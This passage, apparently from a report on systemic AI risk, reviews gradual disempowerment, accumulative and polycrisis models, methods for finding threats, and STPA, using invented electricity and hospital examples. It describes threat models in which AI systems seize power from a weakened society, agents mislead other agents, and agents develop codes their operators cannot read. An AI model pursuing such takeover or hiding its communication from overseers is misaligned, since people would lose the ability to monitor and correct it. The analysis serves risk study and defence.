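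The third premise is the most open to doubt, because people can keep their influence after others stop needing their work. Pensioners do little paid work, and governments still compete for their votes. Norway earns a great deal from oil and gas and has remained a democracy. These cases suggest that laws and habits can protect people whose work the economy does not need. They are weaker evidence about a country that needs almost nobody's work, because pensioners live among people who do work, and Norway still needs its citizens to staff its offices, courts and police.

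### Small harms followed by a shock

Gradual disempowerment does not require anything to collapse, but *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a path that does. In this "accumulative" risk, many smaller harms weaken society until it cannot recover from a shock. The paper contrasts this with "decisive" risk, in which one extremely capable AI system causes a sudden catastrophe.

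The cascade formula can illustrate this. R is the average number of further failures that each failure causes directly. In an invented example, R starts at 0.5, and distrust, poor computer security and unstable markets raise it by 0.05 a year. At the start, one failure leads to an expected total of two, including itself. After five years the total is four, and after nine it is 20. After eleven years R is above 1, and a failure no bigger than the original one could bring down much of the network. An investigator who looked only at that last failure would miss the gradual rise in R, which was most of the cause.

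Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. By then, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of this has ended civilisation. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

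She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She answers that today's world is much more tightly connected, citing COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic supports her claim that shocks spread fast, but it gives less support to the claim that a collapse could be permanent, since most of those economies and supply chains recovered.

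Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as an advantage because it is more realistic and leads analysts to watch for harms that build on one another. That is a good reason to collect data, but the complexity also makes the model hard to refute, since almost any series of bad events would fit it and she leaves where the critical thresholds lie to other work.

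### The polycrisis model

Bales divides his polycrisis model into three claims, so that a critic can reject one without disputing the rest. He claims that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these will do much more damage together than they would separately, and that their combined effect could be an existential catastrophe. The harms he lists include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents, unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power.

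The second claim rests mainly on society's limited capacity to deal with problems. Suppose a national emergency team can handle five serious incidents a week. The team could cope if the only incidents were four cyberattacks a week caused by AI, or if they were two major industrial accidents a week. With both, six incidents arrive each week, and after a year 52 are still waiting.

Bales describes several ways AI could also reduce the capacity itself. Inequality can cause unrest that weakens the government. Repeated disasters exhaust staff and money, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people have the most power to act, but they may feel the least need to because they can pay for private hospitals and gated communities. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong.

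From there, Bales sees three routes to catastrophe. A few people, companies or states could gain so much power that nobody can remove them. People could hand over most decisions to AI systems that compete for narrow interests or pursue poor substitutes for human welfare, such as economic output. Or AI systems could seize power because society had become too weak to stop them.

Bales assumes a world with many centres of power, a manageable pace of change, and no AI agents with insatiable goals. He makes these assumptions only about the start of his scenario and drops them when he discusses how it might end, so a world with many centres of power can turn into one with very few.

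Bales also leaves out most of the ways AI could help. It might strengthen cyber-defence or make governments more capable, and a dramatic accident might lead to rules that prevent other harms. He mentions these possibilities but sets them aside to understand the worst cases. His model therefore shows how the harms could combine, but not whether AI will do more harm than good.

### How the three models differ

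| | Gradual disempowerment | Accumulative risk | Polycrisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mechanism** | Institutions stop needing people and then stop serving them. | Small harms reduce society's ability to recover, and a shock causes collapse. | Several harms at once overload society's ability to respond, so each does more damage. |
| **Point of no return** | People no longer have the money, skills or force to take back control. | Society has become too fragile to recover from the next shock. | Those in control, whether people or AI systems, are too strong for a weakened society to remove. |
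| **Evidence against it** | People keep real influence where AI does most of the work. | Societies recover from shocks as well as before, although harms from AI have grown. | The harms stay separate, or dealing with one also reduces the others. |

The models also predict different warning signs. Under accumulative risk and polycrisis, life becomes visibly harder before the catastrophe, with more attacks, more unrest and less trust, whereas under gradual disempowerment it may improve for years. If a country repaired every blackout within an hour, that would be evidence against Kasirzadeh's model, but it would hardly affect Kulveit and colleagues' argument, especially if AI systems did the repairs.

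The three can also occur together. Bales, citing Kulveit and colleagues, describes a loss of control to many AI systems that is close to gradual disempowerment. In his model, other harms speed up this loss and make it harder to reverse.

None of the three papers estimates a probability, so they offer threat models but not yet risk models. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's personal estimate, from 2024, of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction. They also list where the tipping points lie as an open question.

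### Would people notice and resist?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that, in all these models, people might see what was happening and still fail to stop it. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on influencing laws and public opinion. A country that limits AI may fall behind countries that do not, and the more a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to get round it.

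In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the models of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues underestimate people because they include only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also produce feedback that pushes the other way. Workers who lose their jobs can form movements, and voters who feel watched can elect a government that bans surveillance cameras.

How people interpret a technology can matter as much as what it does. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička expects beliefs about AI to have similar power. He proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people expecting AI to surpass them, possibly long before it does. Predicting that AI will take over could also help prevent it, if the prediction provokes enough resistance to change how companies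 develop and use AI.

Jedlička also doubts that the change would be the same everywhere. Europe's labour protections, China's control of its companies and America's looser rules could lead to very different outcomes. Even within one country, some people may become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others react against systems that seem to limit their freedom. He imagines "AI loyalists", whose incomes depend on the technology, in open conflict with "anti-AI radicals" who have lost theirs.

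His claim that the models contain only reinforcing feedback is overstated. Kasirzadeh's diagram includes temporary recoveries, and she argues that society has some ability to correct itself, which shrinks over time. Kulveit and colleagues devote a section to possible remedies, including taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight and AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. The disagreement is about how strong the corrective forces are and how long they last.

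The history of resistance supports both sides. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the rural workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. These revolts show that people do not simply accept being replaced, but he admits that their direct impact was often short-lived. He also cites the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 to demand limits on the use of AI. Strikes put pressure on employers because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this kind of influence. Resistance therefore has its best chance early, while people still have leverage, but the harm may then be too small to make many of them protest.

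Jedlička concedes that the future could follow the gradual models for a long time before a revolt interrupts it, and that the authorities could end up stronger than before if they suppress the revolt. He also warns against survivorship bias, since having escaped earlier technological traps does not guarantee that societies will escape this one. His critique is a good reason to expect a rougher and less uniform path than the models describe, but a much weaker reason to expect a safe outcome.

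Another reply to the pessimists is that people could keep their influence by owning the AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, who held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison shows that owners can lose their position when an economy changes quickly. It does not show that humanity as a whole would lose power to AI, because the aristocrats lost theirs to other people.

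### What recent data can show

Nobody can measure human influence directly, but in January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues proposed indirect measures, such as labour's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the proportion of popular content that people create, and the complexity of new laws. They did not collect new data on these measures.

Labour's share of income is the easiest measure to find, and it had stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. That stability is evidence against a large loss of economic influence before 2025, but the measure may give little warning of a future loss. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model of automation in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task. Rising wages in 2026 would fit that model and a future in which people keep their jobs equally well. A fall in labour's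 share would also be ambiguous, since trade or weaker unions could cause it.

Some evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on individual steps of the argument. Jedlička describes a controlled study by Nozawa and others (2026) in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to the robots for comfort when their mothers were away. This makes it more plausible that AI could take over roles in people's private lives, but he notes that there is no conclusive evidence that AI replaces human relationships in the long term. Spiro's test of forecasters was too weak to show whether people absorb AI's judgements.

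There is also evidence that the public is not entirely passive. Jedlička cites hunger strikes in 2025, an attempt in 2026 to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data, and surveys that find the public divided over AI's effects on jobs and trust. He accepts that the protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. Counting protests also does not show whether they changed any decision.

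Records of who approved a decision can be equally uninformative. Suppose two councils have each signed the last ten budgets their AI systems wrote. In one, the councillors read every page and signed because the system had learned what they wanted. In the other, nobody has opened a budget for years. Their approval records are identical, and the difference would appear only if both councils rejected a budget and tried to write their own.

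## How are the threats found and listed?

Researchers found some of the threats described so far through experiments or past accidents, and others by reasoning about incentives. An analyst who has to protect a particular sector needs a more orderly method, because nobody can design a specific safeguard against a danger they haven't thought of.

Suppose 40 companies in one country use AI agents to buy and sell electricity. One afternoon, a forecast of weak wind leads a few agents to buy power for the evening. Other agents see the price rising and buy too, until the price is ten times the cost of generation. Then a few agents sell, the rest follow, and the price collapses. Small suppliers that had to buy at the peak go bankrupt.

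An analyst could find this threat by using a decision tree, searching existing lists, examining what the agents can do, or writing a scenario. Each method reveals different parts of the threat.

### A decision tree

Engineers use fault trees to find the ways a machine can fail. They start from the failure they want to prevent and divide its possible causes into branches. If the branches at every fork cover all the possibilities, so do the end points. Critch and Russell built *TASRA* on this principle. Their tree starts from the condition that AI has caused harm on the scale of a society. The analyst then answers up to five questions about the people behind the technology:

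1. Is one group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating it?
2. Did its creators expect it to have a major effect on society?
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society?
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone?
5. Were they acting mainly for a state?

The first "no" decides the type of risk, and five yeses lead to the sixth type. All the examples in the table are invented.

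| Type | Answers | Example in the electricity market |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No to question 1 | Agents from 40 companies react to one another, and the price soars and collapses. |
| 2. Bigger than expected | No to question 2 | A student's free program for charging home batteries becomes popular, and a million batteries start charging in the same minute. |
| 3. Worse than expected | No to question 3 | A company builds an agent to steady prices across the country, and it makes them swing more. |
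| 4. Willful indifference | No to question 4 | A software company knows that its agents push up prices during shortages, but keeps selling them. |
| 5. Criminal weaponization | No to question 5 | A gang uses trading agents to disrupt the market and demands money to stop. |
| 6. State weaponization | Yes to all five | A government uses trading agents to disrupt a rival country's market. |

The original threat belongs to type 1 because no single company made the price soar. An analyst who had thought only of that case could find others by asking what would have to happen in the electricity market to reach each of the other end points. The student's program is easy to overlook because a regulator that inspects energy companies would have no reason to look at it.

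However, asking who is responsible does not explain how the harm happens. Prices might rise because the agents copy one another, collude, or all rely on the same faulty forecast. If no single group is accountable, all three cases are type 1, even though they need different remedies.

Critch and Russell describe mechanisms in short stories that accompany the tree. In one, scientists release a free algorithm that predicts facts about people from public information. Employers use it to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Some rejected applicants cannot find work and steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate, and it leads them to the unemployed. News of the arrests becomes new evidence for the algorithm, which makes it even harder for these people to get a job. An analyst could not have worked out this loop from the five questions.

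The questions can also be hard to answer. If all 40 companies adapted their agents from one developer's model, analysts might disagree about whether the developer was primarily accountable, and would then put the same crash under different types. The answers can change during operation too. A developer who expected no serious risk at release might learn of one a year later and keep selling, which would move the case from type 3 to type 4.

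### Searching existing lists

Someone may already have described the threat. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 entries from 74 documents that classify the risks of AI. The repository is a public database based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and its maintainers keep adding to it.

The team began with a search that produced 17,288 documents. Using software that learns which documents are likely to be relevant, they screened the titles and abstracts of 7,945 and stopped when further screening seemed unlikely to find more. They read 91 in full and accepted 43. Experts later suggested others, which brought the total to 74. The team then copied out every category and subcategory of risk and sorted them in two ways.

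One scheme sorts risks by cause. It records whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. The other sorts them into seven domains, such as misinformation, misuse, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. The team built each scheme by revising an existing taxonomy. They could place about 86% of the entries in each scheme. The rest were too vague or did not describe a risk.

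The sorting helps when authors use terms inconsistently. Some list leaks of personal details from a model's training data under "privacy", and others use that heading for government surveillance. An analyst who compared only the headings would think the two lists covered the same risk.

The electricity threat would count as unintentional harm by AI systems after deployment, and its domain category would be multi-agent risks. Only about five of the 74 frameworks in the repository (7%) cover these risks. An analyst who picked three of the documents at random would have about an 80% chance of finding no mention of them. An analyst who searched the whole collection would be much less likely to miss them.

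The analyst would still learn little about electricity. The team left out documents that dealt with only one category of risk, which might have excluded a detailed study of AI in power trading. The causal scheme also fits groups poorly. About a fifth of the entries it covers went under "other", either because their authors had not said clearly who causes the harm or because the harm comes from people and AI together. In the electricity market, for example, the agents place the orders, but people chose their goals and let them trade without approval.

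Counting entries also doesn't show how dangerous the threats are. The same threat can appear in many documents under different names, so the number of distinct threats is probably well below 1,725. A threat may be common in the database because many authors read the same famous paper, or rare because it is new, which could explain why so few frameworks cover interactions between agents.

Uuk and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, searched the literature for systemic risks alone and arrived at 13 categories, such as the economy, the environment and security. An analyst could use them to check for neglected areas of harm. But the categories are so broad that the economy would include both the collapse in electricity prices and unemployment, which have almost nothing in common except that people lose money.

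### Starting from what a system can do

A company that is about to release a trading agent knows a lot about it that no general list contains. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, set out a way to use this knowledge, based on methods from nuclear power and spaceflight. They call it *aspect-oriented hazard analysis*. The assessor examines four kinds of "aspect":

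- **Capabilities** are what the system can do, such as forecast prices.
- **Domain knowledge** is what it knows about a subject, such as the rules of the electricity market.
- **Affordances** are what its surroundings allow it to do, such as place orders without human approval.
- **Impact domains** are the parts of the world where harm could occur, such as infrastructure or people's finances.

A taxonomy divides each of these into smaller groups, down to individual hazards. The assessor works through them and adds hazards specific to the system. For each aspect, she imagines it at the highest plausible level for this system, with everything else unchanged, and asks what new harm becomes possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this *bottleneck analysis*. One such aspect is the agent's permission to act. If it can only recommend trades, a person can refuse them. If it can place orders, it can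 lose money within seconds. If it can also switch equipment on and off, its mistakes can affect the power supply.

The assessor also considers harm from both *incompetence*, such as an agent misreading a weather forecast, and *competence*. For example, an agent may cause harm by correctly finding the cheapest minute of the day and buying as much as it can in that minute. Ordinary tests are better at finding incompetence, because the tester knows what the right answer was. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms.

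She then traces pathways in both directions. Working *forwards* from the agent's ability to forecast prices, she might write down the original threat: the agent predicts a shortage and buys, other agents follow, the price soars, and suppliers go bankrupt.

She works *backwards* by starting from a harm and asking what would have to happen first. Suppose the harm is a blackout. Supply and demand on a power grid have to match at every moment, so a sudden gap larger than the grid's emergency reserve could cause a blackout. In this invented country, the reserve can cover 2,500 megawatts. A trade by itself changes only who pays whom, so the assessor asks what equipment the agents control. Each company also manages 25,000 home batteries, and each battery draws four kilowatts while charging. The batteries therefore draw up to 100 megawatts per company, or 4,000 megawatts across all 40 companies.

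When the price collapses, every agent starts charging its battery. Demand jumps by 4,000 megawatts within seconds, far more than the reserve can cover. If the batteries started at random times over an hour instead, demand would rise by about 67 megawatts a minute, and power stations might keep up.

The forward chain ended in bankruptcies and did not include batteries. The backward chain showed that the same collapse in prices could also cut off the electricity. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working in both directions because a pathway that looks complete from one end can have gaps when an assessor starts from the other.

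But the assessor might never have found the danger if she had looked at only one company. Its 100 megawatts are 4% of the reserve, an amount a grid can easily absorb. The method was designed to assess one AI system at a time, and its prompt to compare pairs of aspects covers only aspects of the same system. Even for one system, 50 aspects make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, so for larger combinations the advice is to rely on known threats and on ideas for new ones.

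Wisakanto and colleagues do provide one way to get from a single system to many. Their "propagation operators" list ways a harm can spread or grow. In one of their examples, a medical AI system makes biased diagnoses, and the small harms add up as more patients use it. Other hospitals adopt similar models and make the same mistakes (*correlation*). Doctors then adapt their practice to the systems (*entrainment*). An assessor at one electricity company who applied the correlation operator to her own 100 megawatts would ask how many other companies used similar agents, though she might not be able to find out. Wisakanto and colleagues say that better methods for correlated failures across AI systems are among the most important things still missing.

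They deliberately chose breadth over depth because they think "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often better than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Experts in other high-risk fields reviewed the method and praised the two-way tracing, but the spreadsheet that guides assessors through the method was still in early user tests. The reviews suggest that the method is sensible, but they cannot show that people who use it find more threats than people who don't.

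### Writing scenarios

In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) start with groups of interacting AI systems instead of single systems. They wrote detailed scenarios about an electricity grid and a welfare system. For each one, they described who and what takes part, drew the connections between them, and used existing research to work out how the participants might affect one another. They then restated each danger in general terms so that analysts in other sectors could look for it.

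They developed a set of diagrams for this, called *Agentology*. A structure diagram uses different symbols for people, for software that always gives the same output for the same input, and for AI agents whose behaviour is less predictable. Different lines show whether one participant informs another, they exchange messages, or they affect each other only by changing something both can observe, such as a price. A process diagram shows the order of events and marks where a later event strengthens or weakens an earlier one.

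Darius and colleagues look for the feedback. They use researcher Jochen Fromm's classification, in which a group's overall behaviour can affect its members. The group may settle down if some of that feedback counteracts a change, but if all of it reinforces the change, the change grows, as in a nuclear chain reaction. A diagram that included all three companies would have shown the furniture maker's late-payment loop.

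#### The electricity grid

The grid scenario has four levels: homes with solar panels and batteries, companies that pool many homes and trade their power, the national grid, and the lines between countries. Darius and colleagues assume that AI agents work at every level, which goes well beyond current practice.

Their account of herding adds news coverage to the original threat. A forecast leads trading agents to buy, and others follow the rising price. Specialist news services then report the rise, and agents that read the news treat the reports as a further reason to buy. The agents are reacting to their own earlier trades without recognising them. An analyst whose diagram showed only the traders would miss this loop because part of it runs through journalists.

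One suggested trigger, however, is a hopeful forecast for renewable energy. More wind or sunshine normally makes electricity cheaper, so the forecast would be an odd reason to expect a higher price. An agent might make that mistake if it reacted only to the cheerful tone of the news. But the example shows how easily a weak step can go unnoticed in an otherwise plausible story, and why someone who knows the sector should check each one.

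The mix of agents also matters in the scenario. Darius and colleagues imagine three kinds: agents that follow trends, agents that buy when prices look too low and sell when they look too high, and agents that set out to mislead the others. The second kind should steady the market. The third might make a few small purchases to suggest that a trend has begun, wait for the trend-followers to push up the price, and then sell to them. Darius and colleagues expect bubbles of different sizes to form and burst unpredictably when all three kinds are present. This is a testable hypothesis, but they did not simulate it.

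Another danger in the scenario is tacit collusion, as in the lamp market, but here it arises through a shared supplier. If competing electricity companies buy pricing software from the same firm, the software can coordinate their prices even if the companies never communicate. Darius and colleagues compare this to the American case against RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords. The plaintiffs alleged that it used the landlords' confidential data to align rents. A regulator would have to ask where each electricity company bought its software, because there would be no direct links between the companies to find.

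The longest part of the scenario concerns agents that develop their own signals. In experiments, agents trained together on a shared task have invented efficient codes that people cannot read. Darius and colleagues imagine this happening on the grid and trace the stages that follow. The agents interact and develop a code, and operators can no longer follow it. The agents' cooperation comes to depend on the code, which leaves them open to manipulation. An attacker then exploits the code, cooperation breaks down, and the failure spreads until it causes a blackout.

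Each of the seven stages sounds reasonable once the reader has accepted the one before. But even if each of the six steps between them had an 80% chance of happening, the whole chain would have only a 26% chance. The evidence is also stronger for some stages than for others. A cyberattack in Ukraine in 2015 cut off power to about 225,000 households, and in Italy in 2003 failures in the power grid and the communication network made each other worse. These events show that the last stage is possible, but neither involved AI agents, so they are not evidence for the stages in which the agents' code makes the grid fragile.

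#### The welfare system

In the other scenario, public agencies use AI agents to assess claims for benefits, and citizens use agents to apply. One agency's agent gives a claimant a high risk score for fraud. The law does not allow the agent to consider ethnicity, but it uses data such as postcodes that are closely related to ethnicity. It passes only the words "high risk" to the agents of the tax office and the employment service, without the data or method behind them, and those agents treat the label as a fact about the person.

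The agencies' records now seem to confirm one another. If five agencies list the claimant as high risk, an official may think five separate checks agreed, although four of them copied the first. Staff with too many cases have little time to look further. The claimant ends up with a bad reputation across the whole government, even though nobody decided to build a system for rating citizens.

Darius and colleagues base the early steps on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting fraud in benefits and taxes. It used people's place of residence, household size and benefits, though officially not their ethnicity. It could pass its risk reports to other agencies and did not tell the people concerned. The later steps are speculative. The authors know of no welfare system that yet uses groups of interacting agents, and they do not claim that the scenario will come true.

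This loop resembles the one in Critch and Russell's story about arrests. In both, a prediction makes people worse off, and the results then seem to confirm the prediction. Finding the same pattern in hiring and welfare is a reason to look for it elsewhere, for example where insurers or landlords share scores.

A scenario takes a lot of work and covers only the sector it is set in. It also tends to reuse known dangers. Darius and colleagues took herding and collusion from research on financial markets, and they acknowledge that their list overlaps considerably with Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy. Scenarios are useful because they move a known danger into a new setting, where it can have new effects. For example, electricity prices may control a million batteries, so a price crash could switch equipment on or off, which a crash in share prices need not do.

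### Workshops and exercises

All these methods depend on what the analyst already knows. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore advise assessors to collect ideas from specialists and from people the system affects. They also suggest asking language models and having a person choose among the answers. A *foresight workshop* brings specialists and affected people together to imagine how events might unfold. In an *exercise*, they act out a crisis or try out a working system.

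For the electricity market, an analyst could bring together a grid engineer, a trader and a battery installer and ask what might happen on a windless evening. The engineer knows the size of the reserve, the trader knows that the agents follow one another, and the installer knows how many batteries the trading companies control. To see the blackout threat, someone has to combine these facts and add up the megawatts. The three could miss it if, like Anthropic's groups of four agents, they discussed only what they all knew beforehand.

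There is little direct evidence on whether workshops find threats that a careful reader of the existing lists would miss. The AI Risk Repository provides some weak indirect evidence. Of the first 43 documents that Slattery and colleagues accepted for it, 21 came from the search, 13 from following references between documents, and nine from experts. Experts evidently know of material that a search does not find, but they were suggesting lists that somebody had already published, which is easier than thinking of a new threat.

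Exercises with working systems have produced clearer surprises. OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation showed that hundreds of agents could organise an attack together, but some of the resulting harm fell on Hugging Face.

The organisers of a workshop could test its value with little effort by asking everyone to list threats alone beforehand, then counting the threats that appeared only after the discussion. Without this comparison, a long list at the end of the day doesn't show that the discussion produced anything new.

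### Can a list be complete?

Critch and Russell call their tree exhaustive, and logically it is, because every harm must get either a "no" to one of the questions or a "yes" to all five. They also point out that being exhaustive is of little use by itself. Sorting all harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also be exhaustive, but it would be useless.

They describe type 1 as a hedge in case the other five types leave something out. This is an advantage over an earlier taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy, which assumed that a system's creators share a single intention and so had no place for harm from several systems that different people built for different purposes. But a catch-all category makes any scheme complete, no matter which threats the analyst has thought of.

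The tree has a place for every threat, but it does not identify the threats. The blackout caused by home batteries, for example, would have fit under type 1 from the start, but an analyst could have answered all five questions and filled in an example for every type without thinking of the batteries.

Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish three kinds of gap in what assessors know about risks. First, other people may understand a risk well when the assessors do not. Grid engineers know that a sudden jump in demand is dangerous, for example, while a team of AI developers may not. Searching lists and consulting specialists can close this kind of gap. Second, the assessors may know that there is a danger but not how it would develop, and scenarios can help them think it through. Third, there are risks that nobody knows of or understands. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that no current method,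 including their own, can fully deal with these.

Analysts can estimate how many threats they have missed with a technique that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams search for threats separately. One lists 40 and the other lists 30, and 20 threats are on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40, which suggests that it finds about half of all threats. If its 30 threats are half of the total, the total is about 60. The two teams have listed 50 between them, so about ten are missing.

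The estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every threat is equally easy to find, and neither is likely. If both teams had started from the same repository, they might have had 28 threats in common instead of 20. The same calculation would then give a total of about 43, of which they would have listed 42. They would seem to have found nearly everything, but only because they had read the same documents. The figure is therefore best treated as a minimum. If many threats appear to be missing, the search should continue, but a low number of missing threats does not prove that the search is finished.

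Wisakanto and colleagues advise assessors to leave a generous margin for what they cannot foresee, much as Kaplan and Garrick include a category for "other" scenarios. In the electricity market, this margin could be physical reserve capacity. A grid with 5,000 megawatts in reserve would survive the sudden charging of 4,000 megawatts of batteries, or a shortfall of the same size from a cause nobody had listed. But the reserve costs money every year, and the people paying for it will want to know how likely they are to need it.

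## How is harm traced through companies, regulators and users?

A regulator decides how much reserve capacity a power grid should have, companies pay for it, and inspectors check that it exists. A mistake by any of them may contribute to a blackout years later. Safety engineers have developed methods for tracing harm back through organisations like these, and some researchers now apply those methods to AI.

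### Methods that look for a broken part

Suppose a hospital runs out of the sedative it uses in intensive care. An engineer has three older methods for working out how this could happen.

An engineer using a *fault tree*, the method behind *TASRA*, works backwards from the shortage. The hospital runs out if deliveries stop and its own stock is too small, and deliveries stop if the factory or the supplier's lorries break down. An *event tree* works forwards from a first event, such as a breakdown at the factory, and branches according to whether each safeguard works. The supplier may or may not have enough in its warehouse, and if it doesn't, a second supplier may or may not be able to help. *Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts with a list of parts, and the engineer writes down how each could fail and what would follow. For example, a faulty fridge could spoil the hospital's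 stock.

These methods suit machines whose parts fail separately and in known ways. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that the methods miss accidents in which every part works as designed. For example, the ferry system in coastal Washington State once came to a standstill because rental cars could not drive off the boats. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The ferries, cars and device all worked as designed, but the motion of the ferries triggered the device.

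An engineer who thought of this could add it to a fault tree, but she would not find it by searching for broken parts. Fault trees and event trees also assume that an identifiable event starts the harm, as Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. In the late-payment squeeze, every payment agent worked and no identifiable event started the harm.

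### Accidents as failures of control

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) depicts society as a stack of levels above a dangerous process. The government is at the top, followed by regulators and industry associations, the company, its managers, its staff and the work. Laws, rules and plans pass down the stack, and reports of what is happening pass up.

The levels change at different speeds. Rasmussen observed that technology was changing much faster than management, and that law changed even more slowly. A regulator may therefore be writing rules for equipment that companies have already replaced. Rasmussen also complained that a different academic discipline studied each level, which left few people studying how the levels affect one another.

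One of his examples is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Decisions about the ship's stability, passenger numbers, lorry loads, berth design and the timetable contributed to the accident. People in separate departments and organisations made these decisions at different times to keep costs down, and none of them could see how their choice combined with the rest.

Rasmussen thought that many large accidents happen because work gradually drifts towards the limit of what is safe. Managers push for efficiency and workers look for easier ways to do the job, and both move the work closer to that limit. Safety campaigns push the other way. The work can cross the limit without anyone deciding to cross it, and people may be wrong about where it is.

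Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) also treats safety as a matter of control. In her account, a system is safe as long as certain constraints hold, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and accidents happen when those constraints are not enforced well enough. A *controller* enforces the constraints by giving instructions and receiving feedback. According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies this approach to AI, a controller can be an algorithm, a person or an organisation.

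Each controller acts on its own picture of the situation, which can be wrong. When the Mars Polar Lander's legs unfolded, its software received false signals, treated them as a sign of landing, and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

### STPA in a country's hospitals

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) turns this theory into a four-step procedure. A hypothetical shortage shows how it works above the level of a single company.

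In a hypothetical country, 200 hospitals each use 50 vials of a sedative a day, or 10,000 in total. One factory makes the drug, and suppliers keep 200,000 vials in their warehouses. Each hospital has an AI agent that orders medicines, and each supplier has one that decides which orders to fill. A medicines regulator can warn of shortages and limit the size of orders. The hospitals used to keep a ten-day supply of the drug, but their agents were so reliable that managers cut this to three days, which is the kind of drift Rasmussen described.

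#### Losses and hazards

The analyst first identifies the outcomes that the people involved cannot accept, which STPA calls *losses*. These correspond to harms. Here, one loss is that patients die or suffer because they do not get the sedative. Another is that they suffer because they get a dangerous one.

Listing both losses matters because a measure against one can cause the other. Leveson, Couturier and colleagues faced this problem in *Applying System Engineering to Pharmaceutical Safety*, when they studied Vioxx, a painkiller its maker withdrew years after launch, following many reports of harm. In most engineered systems, doing nothing is usually safe, as when a missile is not launched, but keeping a drug off the market can leave patients without treatment.

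In STPA, a *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. In the example, one hazard is that some hospitals have too little of the sedative while others have more than they need. The term is narrower than "a source of possible harm" and excludes conditions that nobody in the system can control, such as an epidemic that raises demand. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, because a longer list makes it hard to notice what is missing.

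#### The control structure

Next the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. The health ministry is at the top, followed by the regulator, the managers of the hospitals and suppliers, their agents, and, at the bottom, the stock of the drug. Arrows pointing down show instructions, and arrows pointing up show feedback.

Such a diagram can cover a whole country. The one for Vioxx runs from the US Congress through the drug regulator, the companies and the doctors to the patients, and also includes insurers, researchers and scientific journals. Leveson and colleagues left out pharmacies and other parts that played no important role in the case.

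Engineers can build the diagram from interviews and technical documents. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) notes that engineers typically consult designers, managers, policymakers, other engineers and operators. An analyst who consulted only these groups about the sedative might not hear from the nurses who see the cupboard emptying.

Drawing the diagram can reveal problems immediately. In the example, suppliers report their stock to the regulator, but no arrow runs from the hospitals' storerooms to the regulator, so it can't tell a hospital that is running out from one that is hoarding. The 200 purchasing agents also draw on the same warehouses, and none of them can see what the others are ordering.

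#### Unsafe control actions

The analyst considers four ways each instruction or action in the diagram could be unsafe. A controller might fail to take the action when it is needed, take it when it is harmful, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or too late.

| Control action | Not taken | Taken | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
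| **The regulator warns of a shortage** | Stocks are about to run out, and doctors do not know that they should switch patients to another drug. | No shortage is coming, but the warning causes a rush of orders that creates one. | The warehouses are already low, and all the purchasing agents order at once. | Does not apply, because a warning is a single act. |
| **The regulator limits order sizes** | Some hospitals hoard the drug. | The limit is the same for every hospital and too low for the largest. | The regulator announces the limit a day in advance, and the agents order before it starts. | The limit ends before the warehouses have refilled. |
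| **A supplier's agent releases stock** | The agent waits for a higher price while hospitals run out. | The agent sends extra vials to a hospital that has plenty. | The agent fills the earliest orders before the most urgent ones. | The agent keeps sending extra vials after a hospital's emergency has ended. |

Every entry needs a context, as the late warning shows. If warnings were always harmful, no controller would have the power to issue them.

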